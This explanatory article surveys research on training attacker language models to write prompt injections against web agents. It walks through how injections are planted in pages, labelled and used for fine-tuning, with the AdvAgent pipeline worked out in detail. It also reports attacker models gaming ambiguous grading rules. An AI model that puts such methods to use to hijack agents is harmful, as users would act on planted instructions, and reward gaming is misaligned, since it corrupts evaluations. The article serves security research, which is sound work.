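# Attacker models trained on successful and failed prompt injections against web agents

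## Background: web agents, planted instructions and attacker models

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types and submits on a user's behalf. People use web agents to book flights, fill in forms and shop. These agents also read text written by strangers, such as product reviews, forum posts and advertisements, which can contain instructions meant for the agent. A prompt injection is text planted to make an agent follow the planter instead of the user. People wrote the first prompt injections by hand. Researchers and AI companies have since trained language models to write them, using records of which earlier attempts worked and which failed. These models are called attacker models, and the agents they attack are called target agents.

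### What a web agent receives and returns

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that work from screenshots and move a pointer, agents that read the page's code, agents that call a website's programming interface directly, and hybrids of these. They all run mostly the same loop. The model gets the user's request and the current state of the page, chooses one action, carries it out, looks at the result and chooses again. Its later actions therefore depend on what the pages show it along the way.

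In an example from *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to buy one share of company A (the paper uses real company names). The agent receives the request, the trading page's HTML code and a screenshot of the page. It returns an action $(o, r, e)$, made up of an operation $o$ (type), an argument $r$ (the name of company A) and a page element $e$ (the box for the stock's name). The site updates, and the agent goes on to the quantity and the order button. The action at step $t$ is $a_t = \Pi(s_t, T, A_t)$, where $\Pi$ is the language model, $s_t$ the page's code and screenshot at that step, $T$ the request and $A_t$ the list of actions so far.

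The agent in that work was SeeAct, which Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. It works in two stages. The model first looks at the screenshot and describes the next action in words. It then matches the description to an element in the page's code, and in the best-performing version it picks from a shortlist of elements written out as HTML text. SeeAct is arranged this way because web pages are large. One page in the paper has 423 elements, and its code comes to 186,490 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while the screenshot takes only 1,445. Page code can carry labels that a browser never draws on the screen, so in the second stage the model may read text that a person looking at the page would not see.

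### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose someone has planted text in the trading page telling the agent to enter company B. If the text works, the agent returns the same operation on the same box but enters company B as the name, and the user buys the wrong share.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks of this kind. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the hostile text came from the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model that retrieves outside documents also takes in text from people who have no access to the conversation. They showed that instructions on an open web page could steer Bing's chat assistant while staying invisible to the person viewing the page. They argued that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions". A language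 model receives both as the same kind of input, with nothing to mark which sentences have authority, whereas an ordinary program keeps its code separate from the data it handles.

A web agent cannot ignore the page and obey only the user, because it needs the page to find out where the box is, what the share costs and which button places the order. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, contrast this with agents that call documented software functions, which can plan from the documentation without reading anything a stranger wrote. A web agent has to look at the rendered page first, where the site's own buttons appear alongside third-party content. Separating the two would still not be enough for every task since, as Chow and colleagues note, an agent that has to summarise product reviews must read them.

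The dependence has limits, though. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of how much each task in WebArena, a standard collection of web tasks, needs from the page. A program fixed in advance could do 81% of the tasks without a language model reading any page data. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text, but not to choose new actions based on it. No task resembled "open the email from my boss and do whatever it says", where the page is the source of the instructions. So most tasks need the page only for data and controls. But to exploit this, somebody must describe each website's operations beforehand, which Chow and colleagues had to do by hand.

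They also distinguish two attacker goals. In control-flow hijacking, the agent takes actions that the user's task never called for, such as opening a settings page and sending private data elsewhere. In outcome manipulation, the task stays the same but its result changes, such as buying company B instead of company A. Chow and colleagues leave outcome manipulation outside the scope of their defence.

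Papers differ on who could plant the text. Xu and colleagues let the attacker edit the page's code, and have in mind a dishonest site developer or a contaminated software library. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) objects to such assumptions because somebody who controls the form fields on a checkout page can collect card numbers directly, without using an agent. The objection has some force in the share example too, since whoever can rewrite an order form can presumably change what it submits. Hidden text would be harder to notice, though, because human customers' orders would go through as normal. In *WASP*'s own tests, attackers can only post issues and comments on a site that someone else runs. A success rate measured with the whole page under the attacker's control is weak evidence of what a commenter could do.

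### What counts as success

An attack is targeted when the attacker chooses in advance which wrong action the agent should take. In the example, the agent must buy company B, and the attack fails if the agent buys company C or gives up. Most work on attacker models also assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can run the target agent and see what it does but cannot inspect its weights or internal probabilities. This assumption fits commercial agents, whose makers mostly keep the models closed.

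Attackers with black-box access can differ in how much they know about the user, which can considerably affect how often their injections succeed. Evtimov and colleagues found that injections mentioning the user's task diverted an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% of trials, compared with 32% for generic injections.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent carried out the injected instructions. Its meaning depends on what counts as a trial and when observation ends. In *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark for agents that call software tools, a direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent's next action runs the harmful tool. Xu and colleagues also score single steps, and require the agent's action to match the attacker's chosen triple exactly. Neither measure covers the agent's actions through the end of the task.

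Evtimov and colleagues found that injections diverted web agents from the user's task much more often than they achieved the attacker's goal. They planted hand-written injections in working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and of the forum Reddit, then ran 84 test cases per agent and scored each twice. A language model judged whether the agent had left the user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 left the task in about 72 of the 84 cases and completed the attacker's goal in about 14. For one GPT-4o agent, the counts were roughly 36 and 3. They call this "security through incompetence" because the agents started on the attacker's task but failed to finish it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so it would be unwise to rely on this gap.

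The share example may behave differently from those cases. Once the agent has typed company B, the remaining steps are the same as in the user's task, so an agent that can finish that task needs no further skill to finish the attack. But a confirmation page will probably show company B's name, which gives the agent a chance to notice the error. A step-level rate doesn't measure how often the agent finishes the attack or notices the error.

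Multiplying step success rates does not reliably predict how many tasks an agent will complete. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4V got 62% to 65% of individual steps right on recorded pages when people matched its described actions to page elements. At that rate, it would complete about 5% of tasks with seven steps, a typical length for these tasks. But with the same human help on live websites, it completed 51.1% of tasks, partly because a live site allows more than one route to the goal, while tests on recorded pages count only the recorded route as correct.

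Success rates also depend on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people wrote injections against 13 models. The participants made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is a success rate of 3.2% over all attempts, or 12.8% over the judged ones.

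### Three earlier ways of producing attacks

The competition shows that handwritten injections still work. Participants found injections that worked on all 13 models, although only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant, Claude Opus 4.5. But writing injections by hand is laborious because a person has to think up, try and reword each one, and the prize pool for the three-week competition was $40,000.

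Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search, though for attacks on chat models. Their aim was a jailbreak, text that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string over many rounds. Each round uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements, tries a batch of them, and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so Zou and colleagues optimised the string on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then tried it on closed ones. It succeeded in up to 84% of cases against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but in only 2.1% against Claude. The strings tend to be gibberish, which makes them easy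 to filter. The method did even worse against web agents. Xu and colleagues used it to optimise injections on an open model and planted them in pages for SeeAct, but none of the trials produced the targeted action.

A third approach uses no gradients. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses a general-purpose language model, instructed to play the attacker. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. After a failure, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score and tries again. This method found jailbreaks against GPT-4 for 48% of a hundred harmful requests, using about 24 queries per success, whereas GCG's budget was around 256,000 queries per request. It found none against Claude 2. The attacker's weights never change, so what it learns about the target is kept only in the conversation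 and does not carry over to the next request.

### What an attacker model changes

Training can put that knowledge into a model's weights in two basic ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer adjusts an existing language model's weights so that it is more likely to write text like the examples it is shown, which here are injections that worked. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. Imitating successes alone teaches a model nothing about near misses, whereas reinforcement learning can also use failures, provided that some attempts succeed.

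Using a language model to attack another model and training the attacker on its results are both older ideas than web agents. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a language model first generated test questions without special training. It was then trained with supervised fine-tuning on the questions that drew harmful replies from the target, and with reinforcement learning to write questions that drew the most harmful replies.

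Two generators from 2024 show how this changes the time each attack takes. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran GCG on 445 harmful requests and collected the strings that worked, including many that GCG would have thrown away. They kept the 318 requests for which they had strings that worked on both of their target models, and fine-tuned a model to write such strings for requests it had not seen. It produces 200 strings for a request in about 4 seconds. A hundred test requests took 6 minutes, compared with 122 hours for separate GCG runs. The 6 minutes doesn't include the GCG runs behind the training data, which at the same pace would have taken more than 500 hours. The success rate on one of the targets, Llama 2, was 99%, counting a request as broken if any of its 200 strings worked. On average, about 11 of the 200 did.

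Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, alternated between searching for readable additions to a request and fine-tuning the generator on what the search found, so that each round of search began from a better generator. The trained model produces an attack in one or two seconds, while earlier search methods took between 20 minutes and several hours. Paulus and colleagues describe the computation as amortised, meaning that the time spent on training is spread over all the attacks the model later generates. This greatly helps someone attacking thousands of requests, but not someone attacking only one. Training uses the target's output probabilities, which black-box access does not provide.

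Both generators target chat models, where the attacker types the text and wants a compliant answer. Web agents are harder to attack because the injection has to work from inside a page that the agent visits at someone else's request, and success may require one exact action, such as entering company B's name in a particular box. Xu and colleagues argue that the earlier generators struggle with such complex goals, and they trained an attacker model on successful and failed injections against SeeAct. The model takes a new page's code as input and generates the injection without a new search or a human writer.

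## How attempts are generated, run and labelled

An attacker model learns from records of attempts, each containing an injection, the page that carried it, the attacker's goal and a label showing whether the injection worked. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes how to produce such a record. A scenario specifies the user's task, the attacker's harmful goal and the part of the content where the attacker may write. The attacker receives some information about the situation and proposes an injection. The target agent runs with the injection in place, and a judge (a program or a language model) decides from the run and the resulting state whether the goal was achieved. The attacker can then use the outcome to write its next injection.

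### From candidate to record

Xu and colleagues generated candidate injections with GPT-4, which had no special training for this purpose. They gave it a page's code and asked for text that would mislead a web agent into taking the targeted action. It wrote 10 candidates for each of the 240 training tasks, with sampling set to vary the wording. This implies about 2,400 runs of the target agent if each candidate ran once.

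Xu and colleagues inserted each candidate into a part of the page's code that browsers do not display, next to the element the agent was about to use. SeeAct then chose its next action, and they labelled the candidate a success or a failure. They collected all of this data before training the attacker model, so its training never included SeeAct's responses to texts the attacker model had written.

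Other projects place the text differently. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker model that may change one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a few ordinary files. The researchers pause the target's run when it reaches that content, insert the injection and let the run continue. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the website during training with a world model, here a language model that predicts the next page from the current page and the agent's action. The attacker requests a notice, and the world model writes it into the next page, toning down or dropping requests that no real page would plausibly show. New tasks are easier to add because nobody has to build a site for them, but the simulated page may behave in ways a real one would not.

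A label holds only for the agent the injection was tested on. If the agent keeps changing and nobody relabels the collection, more and more of the attacks labelled successful will no longer work. Hashmi and colleagues retrain the target agent between rounds, so they keep the old injections, discard their labels and run every injection again.

### Matching, checking and judging

Xu and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the agent's next action exactly matches the one the attacker chose. This rule is easy to check and requires no interpretation, but it misses cases where the agent reaches the attacker's goal by another route or a few steps later. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, so that the agent would take several reasonable steps before the harmful one. They kept the goals and injection points the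 same. The success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against one defence and from 6.2% to 20.8% against another. A label based on the next action alone would have recorded these delayed successes as failures.

A program can instead inspect the environment. In the share example, it would look for company B's shares in the user's account, whichever boxes the agent had used. According to *AutoPI* (2026), agent benchmarks usually have a program read either the environment's state or the agent's tool calls, and some add a judge model for criteria that a program cannot check. However, somebody has to write a check for every goal and control the environment well enough to run it. Checks on the final state also ignore how the agent got there, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out. They might miss an agent that sent out private data and then deleted the sent message.

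A judge model reads the run and gives a verdict. It can assess goals that leave no clear trace in the environment, such as a summary that gives the user a false impression of a product, but it makes more mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic verdicts on web-agent runs with those of experts. No judge model exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. Rule-based checks tended to miss successes and found only 55.9% of them. One such check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

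Judges seem to have improved since. Hashmi and colleagues compared their judge with a strict program that examined the submitted form in a real browser. The judge accepted every run that the program passed, and its precision was 82% to 89% by their counts. Human labels are imperfect too, as pairs of annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. All three comparisons concern whether an agent finished the user's task. It may be easier or harder to judge whether an agent obeyed an injection, depending on the attacker's goal.

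### What wrong labels teach

A false positive is a failed injection recorded as a success, which the attacker model learns to imitate. When a working injection is recorded as a failure (a false negative), training loses a good example or, if the model also trains on failures, teaches it to avoid text that works.

Suppose the labeller makes errors at random, with false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the expected label as

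$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is the true outcome (1 or 0) and $\tilde r$ the recorded one. Failed injections average $\rho^+$ and working ones average $1-\rho^-$. With rates of 10% and 20%, the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. A training method that compares attempts with one another still gets a signal pointing the right way, only a weaker one.

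False positives do more harm when successes are rare. If 48 of 2,400 attempts (2%) work, a labeller that wrongly passes 2% of the failures adds 47 false successes. Nearly half of the "successful" examples would then be useless, and a model fine-tuned to imitate them would learn from the false successes as well as the real ones. A 2% false-negative rate would lose only one good example.

Labelling errors that the model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi's evidence comes from training models on mathematics, code and similar tasks. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. When a checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to write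 the word instead of solving the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether random false positives or random false negatives do more damage. Gupta and Joshi cite coding experiments in which false positives did more damage when the gap in the formula was the same size. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found little difference: with one error rate at 5% and the other at 50%, the best reward was 0.878 or 0.896, depending on which was higher, compared with 0.892 when both were at 5%. The paper warns against concluding from such results that one kind of error is generally preferable. For attacker models, I expect exploitable false positives to matter most, because these models are trained to find inputs that make another system go wrong, and the labeller is also a system they could fool.

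Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous grading rules. In one exercise the target had to avoid Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which made the grading program register a violation. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found more of this behaviour, and simpler attacks, when training used one goal and a single automatic detector to supply the reward. Training on many goals, each with its own written criteria for a judge model, produced no significant cases. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked all their attacks by hand for exploits of the scoring. Manual checking is feasible for a final set of results, but hardly for every attempt in a long training run.

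### Who can see the outcome

An attacker learns at least a label from each attempt. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) separates whether the planted action happened from whether the agent also completed the user's task. An attacker who gets both signals can favour injections that leave the user's task intact, which the user is less likely to notice. An attacker with more access could also see the agent's full output or, with deeper access still, its private reasoning and the probabilities it gave to each token.

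Access to this feedback depends on whose agent the attacker is running:

| Feedback | Outsider attacking a stranger's agent | Outsider testing on their own account | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted action happened | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| User's task completed | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Full output | Rarely | Yes, as far as the product shows it | Yes |
| Private reasoning, token probabilities | No | Seldom | Yes |

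In a live attack, an outside attacker can see the planted action only if it produces something they can access, such as an email sent to their address. The owner of the trading site would see an order for company B, but someone who had only posted a comment there would not. Chen and colleagues therefore treat knowledge of the user's task as a stronger assumption, which is realistic when the attacker controls the test environment or a developer is testing its own model. They also object to an earlier search method by Nasr and colleagues because it used the target's full output, which someone who plants text in another person's email typically cannot read.

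The objection applies to live attacks but is weaker for rehearsals. Anyone who can buy access to an agent can act as both user and attacker, plant text on their own page and see how the agent responds. The agent used in rehearsal may still differ from the victim's in its instructions, memory or connected accounts.

Nasr and colleagues treat access to token probabilities as a separate level between seeing only the model's output and having its weights. These probabilities help an attacker tell which failed attempts came closer to working. If one injection raises the probability of the planted action from 1% to 30% and another leaves it at 1%, both will usually be labelled "failed", but only the first is worth refining. OpenAI's attacker sometimes receives the target's whole run after an attempt, often with these probabilities. This helps OpenAI find weaknesses, but the resulting success rate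 may overstate what an outsider could achieve in the same number of tries.

### Ruling out impossible attacks

An attacker model rewarded only for success may learn to change things that no outsider could change, such as the format of the agent's search tool or the file where users keep their standing instructions. These attempts would be recorded as successes but would provide no information about real attacks.

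Wallace and colleagues prevent this partly by fixing in advance where the attacker may write. Programs and language models then check each proposed attack, for example its length or whether it fits the format of the tool response it replaces. An attack that breaks the rules gets a reward of 0 even if the target would have obeyed it. When the attacker replaces an image, the new one must preserve the facts the user's task requires, because otherwise the attacker could win by making the task impossible.

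Hashmi and colleagues score a malformed proposal −1 instead of 0. This matters when successes are rare, because if every attempt in a group scores 0, a training method that compares them cannot favour permitted texts over forbidden ones. They also give no credit when a server breaks down during a run, or when the simulated page fails to show the requested notice. Their test for the notice is loose, however. A page passes if it contains 60% of the longer words in a marker phrase, even if it lacks the controls the task needs.

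Whether an injection counts as valid depends on the attacker. A check written for attackers who can only post comments would reject all of Xu and colleagues' injections, because they are in the page's code.

### Crediting only the failures an attack causes

The attacker in *AdvSim2Real* succeeds if the agent fails to complete the user's task, and it does not need to cause a particular action. This makes attempts hard to label, because agents also fail some tasks when they are not attacked. Before any training, the target agent completed 74.89% of 150 test tasks with no attack and 48.07% under attack.

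Out of 100 runs, the agent succeeds in about 75 without an attack and about 48 under attack. Rewarding the attacker for every failure would credit it with all 52 failures under attack, though about 25 would have happened anyway. An attacker that planted meaningless text would still be rewarded for those 25, and training would reinforce whatever text happened to be on the page when the agent made its own mistake.

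Hashmi and colleagues therefore reward only success flips. They first run the target without an attack several times on each task and save the runs. They then replay each saved run up to the step the attacker has chosen, insert the injection and let the agent continue. The attacker earns credit only where the original run succeeded and the replay fails:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, b_i\, v_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

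Here $c_i$ is 1 if clean run $i$ succeeded, $b_i$ is 1 if its replay failed, and $v_i$ is 1 if the injected notice appeared on the page. (The full reward also subtracts a penalty for proposals that resemble one another.)

Suppose three of four clean runs succeed. A meaningless injection leaves all four outcomes unchanged, so it scores 1/4 if every failure is counted and 0/3 under the success-flip reward. An injection that makes two of the three successful runs fail scores 3/4 when counting every failure and 2/3 under the success-flip reward.

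The example assumes that a replay with a meaningless injection ends as the original did. In practice, the replay uses the same history and sampling seed but does not reproduce all of the randomness in the model servers, so the agent may fail the second time by chance. In the extreme case, where the two outcomes are independent and the agent solves the task 75% of the time, meaningless text would still score 25%. The method therefore removes recurring mistakes but only some intermittent ones.

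Many of the agent's mistakes recur. In three clean runs of each test task, the untrained agent failed 113 times out of 450, and 66 of those failures were on 22 tasks that it never solved. The attacker gets no credit for attacks on tasks with no clean success. Chance still affects the results on other tasks. Across 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked test runs, covering the agent before and during training, 29.1% went from success to failure and 5.5% from failure to success. The attack can hardly explain the changes from failure to success, so their rate roughly indicates how often a verdict changes by chance. Chance probably matters less in training, because the replays there share a saved history and these test pairs did not.

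In 13.4% of flips, the agent took the same actions in both runs and only its closing message differed, which makes these flips doubtful for another reason. In one such case, the world model responded to the agent's click on the submit button with a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent told the user this. On a real website, a planted warning would not stop the form from being submitted.

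This correction matters less for targeted attacks, because an agent will rarely buy company B by mistake when there is no injection. It is still needed when the planted action is something the agent might do anyway, such as pressing a reset button. Running the same task without the injection would show how often that happens.

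## Learning from a fixed record: AdvAgent

*AdvWeb* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, October 2024) presented the first version of the attacker model. The final version, *AdvAgent* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The model learns from the GPT-4 injections described above, ten for each training task, which are all generated and labelled before training starts.

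The attacker model starts as Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate injections that worked, then learns from comparisons between successful and failed injections on the same page.

Xu and colleagues' model only has to learn wording that makes an agent accept an argument substituted by the attacker, such as company B's name. The text always goes next to the page element that the agent is about to use, so the model does not choose a location. The model also leaves a gap in the text for the attacker's argument, and an ordinary program fills it in afterwards.

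### Stage one: imitating the successes

Stage one is supervised fine-tuning. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_h \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} \log \pi_\theta\big(q_i^{(p)} \mid h\big).$$

Here $h$ is the code of a page, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the training pages. For each page, $n_1$ is the number of recorded injections that worked, and $q_i^{(p)}$ is the $i$-th of them ($p$ for positive). The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(q \mid h)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly the text $q$ given the page $h$.

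The loss falls as the recorded successes become more probable. If the probability of one text rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its contribution to the loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9. Any particular text of a few dozen words starts out very improbable, so the useful effect is that the model becomes more likely to write texts like the successful ones for new pages.

Xu and colleagues added this stage because reinforcement learning tends to be unstable. The second stage can then refine a model that already writes plausible injections.

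Imitating successful texts also reinforces words that had nothing to do with their success, because the loss raises the probability of every word in them. If GPT-4 opened most of its candidates with the same polite phrase, the phrase would appear in both successes and failures, yet stage one would reinforce it as strongly as the words that influenced the agent.

### Stage two: comparing successes with failures

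Stage two uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Xu and colleagues chose partly because successes against a web agent are sparse. Developers commonly use DPO to train chat models on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. In AdvAgent the target agent's behaviour takes the place of the person's preference, so an injection that worked counts as preferred to one that failed. The loss is

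$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_h \sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_2} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta\big(q_i^{(p)} \mid h\big)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\big(q_i^{(p)} \mid h\big)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta\big(q_j^{(n)} \mid h\big)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\big(q_j^{(n)} \mid h\big)} \right).$$

Here $q_j^{(n)}$ is the $j$-th recorded injection that failed on the page ($n$ for negative), and $n_2$ is the number of failures. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the end of stage one. $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model may usefully move from the reference.

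Each fraction is the model's current probability of a text divided by the reference model's probability of the same text. The logarithm of this fraction, the log-ratio, is zero if the probability has not changed, positive if the text has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Long or unusual texts have tiny probabilities regardless of their quality, so dividing by the reference probability ensures that the log-ratio measures only the change since stage one.

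This example uses one success and one failure on the share-trading page, with $\beta = 0.1$ (an illustrative value, since Xu and colleagues give none). At the start of stage two the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If, after some training, the success has a log-ratio of +2, it is about 7.4 times as likely as before. If the failure has a log-ratio of −3, it is about a twentieth as likely. The expression in the brackets is then $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss falls to about 0.474.

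With $\beta = 0.5$, the same two log-ratios would give a bracket of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, so moving the model further would reduce the loss very little. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

The size of each update also depends on how well the model already separates the pair. Writing $\Delta$ for the success's log-ratio minus the failure's, the gradient for one pair is

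$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(q^{(p)} \mid h\big) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(q^{(n)} \mid h\big)\right].$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.378 when $\Delta$ reaches 5, as in the example. If the model had moved the wrong way, to $\Delta = -5$, the factor would be 0.622. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

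The reference term can also limit how much a model improves. *SecPO* (2026) studies Meta-SecAlign, a model trained by DPO to resist injections, and attributes part of its remaining weakness to the DPO loss, which keeps the trained model close to the undefended one. Replacing the loss cut attack success rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. DPO also keeps an attacker model close to its reference model, but AdvAgent's reference model has already been through stage one and often succeeds. If stage one had produced a poor attacker, staying close to it would presumably have made the final attacker weaker.

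### Which pages contribute

The double sum in the DPO loss pairs every success on a page with every failure on the same page. A page with three successes and seven failures gives $3 \times 7 = 21$ pairs. A page where all ten candidates succeeded or all ten failed gives none.

| Successes | Failures | Examples for stage one | Pairs for stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
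| 3 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Stage one therefore takes most of its examples from easy pages, where nearly any wording worked, while stage two takes most of its pairs from pages where about half the candidates worked, so the wording evidently mattered.

Pages on which GPT-4 never succeeded contribute to neither stage, and there could be many of them. If each of ten candidates had an independent 10% chance of working, about 35% of pages would have no success. A better attacker would be most useful on those pages, but the record has no example of what would work there.

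### What the failures add

Xu and colleagues show two pairs of nearly identical injections that had opposite results. In the first pair, both texts pose as a correction to the user's request and differ by one pronoun. The agent entered the company the user had asked for when given one version, and the attacker's company when given the other. In the second pair, which concerns a search for a drug's side effects, adding one word made a failed injection succeed.

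DPO is well suited to pairs like these because its loss depends only on the tokens from the first difference onward. A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Two texts that begin the same way therefore have identical terms up to the first difference, and those terms cancel in the DPO loss.

Suppose that after stage one the model gives each of the two pronouns a probability of 0.5 at that point, and that stage two moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. If the rest of the text is equally likely after either pronoun, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.589, entirely because one word's odds changed. Stage one would also have made the winning pronoun more likely, but it would have done the same for all the words around it, without singling out the pronoun as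 the word that mattered.

Two printed pairs are too few to show how common such cases are. A commercial model can respond differently to the same input, so some pairs may have opposite labels only by chance. If most did, stage two would be fitting noise and should bring little improvement on new tasks.

Adding the second stage raised the attacker model's success rate on the test from 69.5% to 97.5%. The biggest gain was on cooking websites, where the rate rose from 49.2% to 98.0%.

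This is the paper's best evidence that failed attempts are worth keeping, but the second model both saw the failures and received more training. Xu and colleagues compared only stage one with the full procedure. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a model given the same amount of further training on successes alone. More imitation could hardly have taught the model to avoid the losing pronoun in particular, so the failures probably account for much of the 28-point difference, but it can't all be attributed to them.

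### Why a fixed record differs from learning during attacks

Xu and colleagues describe the procedure as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Unlike most models trained by reinforcement learning, AdvAgent's attacker model generates no prompt injections of its own during training.

AdvAgent needs relatively few runs of the target agent, because training requires no access to the target after the roughly 2,400 runs that produced the record. Chen and colleagues, who train their attacker during the attack, allow up to 260 evaluations for each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal. At that rate, 240 tasks with one goal each would take up to 62,400 evaluations.

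The saving has a drawback, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked example they were +2 and −3. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 have the same difference and give the same loss of 0.474, but the successful text has then fallen to about 37% of its earlier probability. The probability lost by both texts has gone to other texts, which may not be in the record. The loss is the same whether those texts are better attacks than anything GPT-4 wrote or useless.

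A model that kept attacking during training would soon find out which of its new texts work, because it would try some of them and adjust to the results. With a fixed record, the new texts are not tried until the final test. AdvAgent did very well on that test, so its drift from the recorded texts cannot have been harmful there, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees that such drift will be harmless.

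The model also cannot find a kind of injection that GPT-4 never tried, except by accident, though it can combine and refine those in the record. Xu and colleagues list the reliance on offline feedback as a limitation and suggest that an attacker using live feedback from the agent might uncover deeper weaknesses.

### The test against SeeAct

The tasks came from Mind2Web, which contains 2,350 tasks recorded on 137 real websites. Xu and colleagues chose 440 tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking in which a wrong action could have serious consequences. They trained on 240 and tested on the other 200, scoring the results with the same exact-match rule they had used to label the record.

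The attacker model succeeded on 97.5% of test cases when SeeAct ran on GPT-4V and on 99.8% when it ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The lowest rate in any domain was 94.4%, for medical sites with GPT-4V. Both overall figures are unweighted averages of the four domain rates. The spread reported with them, 2.0 points for GPT-4V, measures variation between domains, not between repeated training runs.

The 2024 version compares these figures with results from four methods that other researchers had built for jailbreaking chat models. All four scored 0% in every domain. GCG and AutoDAN, a genetic search for readable jailbreaks, both need access to a model's internals, so Xu and colleagues prepared the texts for both on LLaVA-NeXT, an open model. COLD-Attack also needs a model's gradients. Catastrophic Jailbreak varies the settings a model uses to sample its words.

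These comparisons are weak evidence of how good AdvAgent is. The older methods were designed to make a model agree to a harmful request, while the test required one exact wrong action. GCG and AutoDAN were also at a disadvantage because their attacks had to transfer from one model to another. Transfer hurts AdvAgent too, since its successful injections against GPT-4V worked only 18% of the time on Gemini. A fairer comparison would be with a person, or a language model not trained for the task, writing injections for the same target with the same number of tries.

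Xu and colleagues also tested the attack against prompt-based defences, which add wording to the agent's instructions, typically a warning about commands in the page, without changing the model. They found that existing defences gave only limited protection, perhaps because a warning is only more text in the model's input and the injection can still override it.

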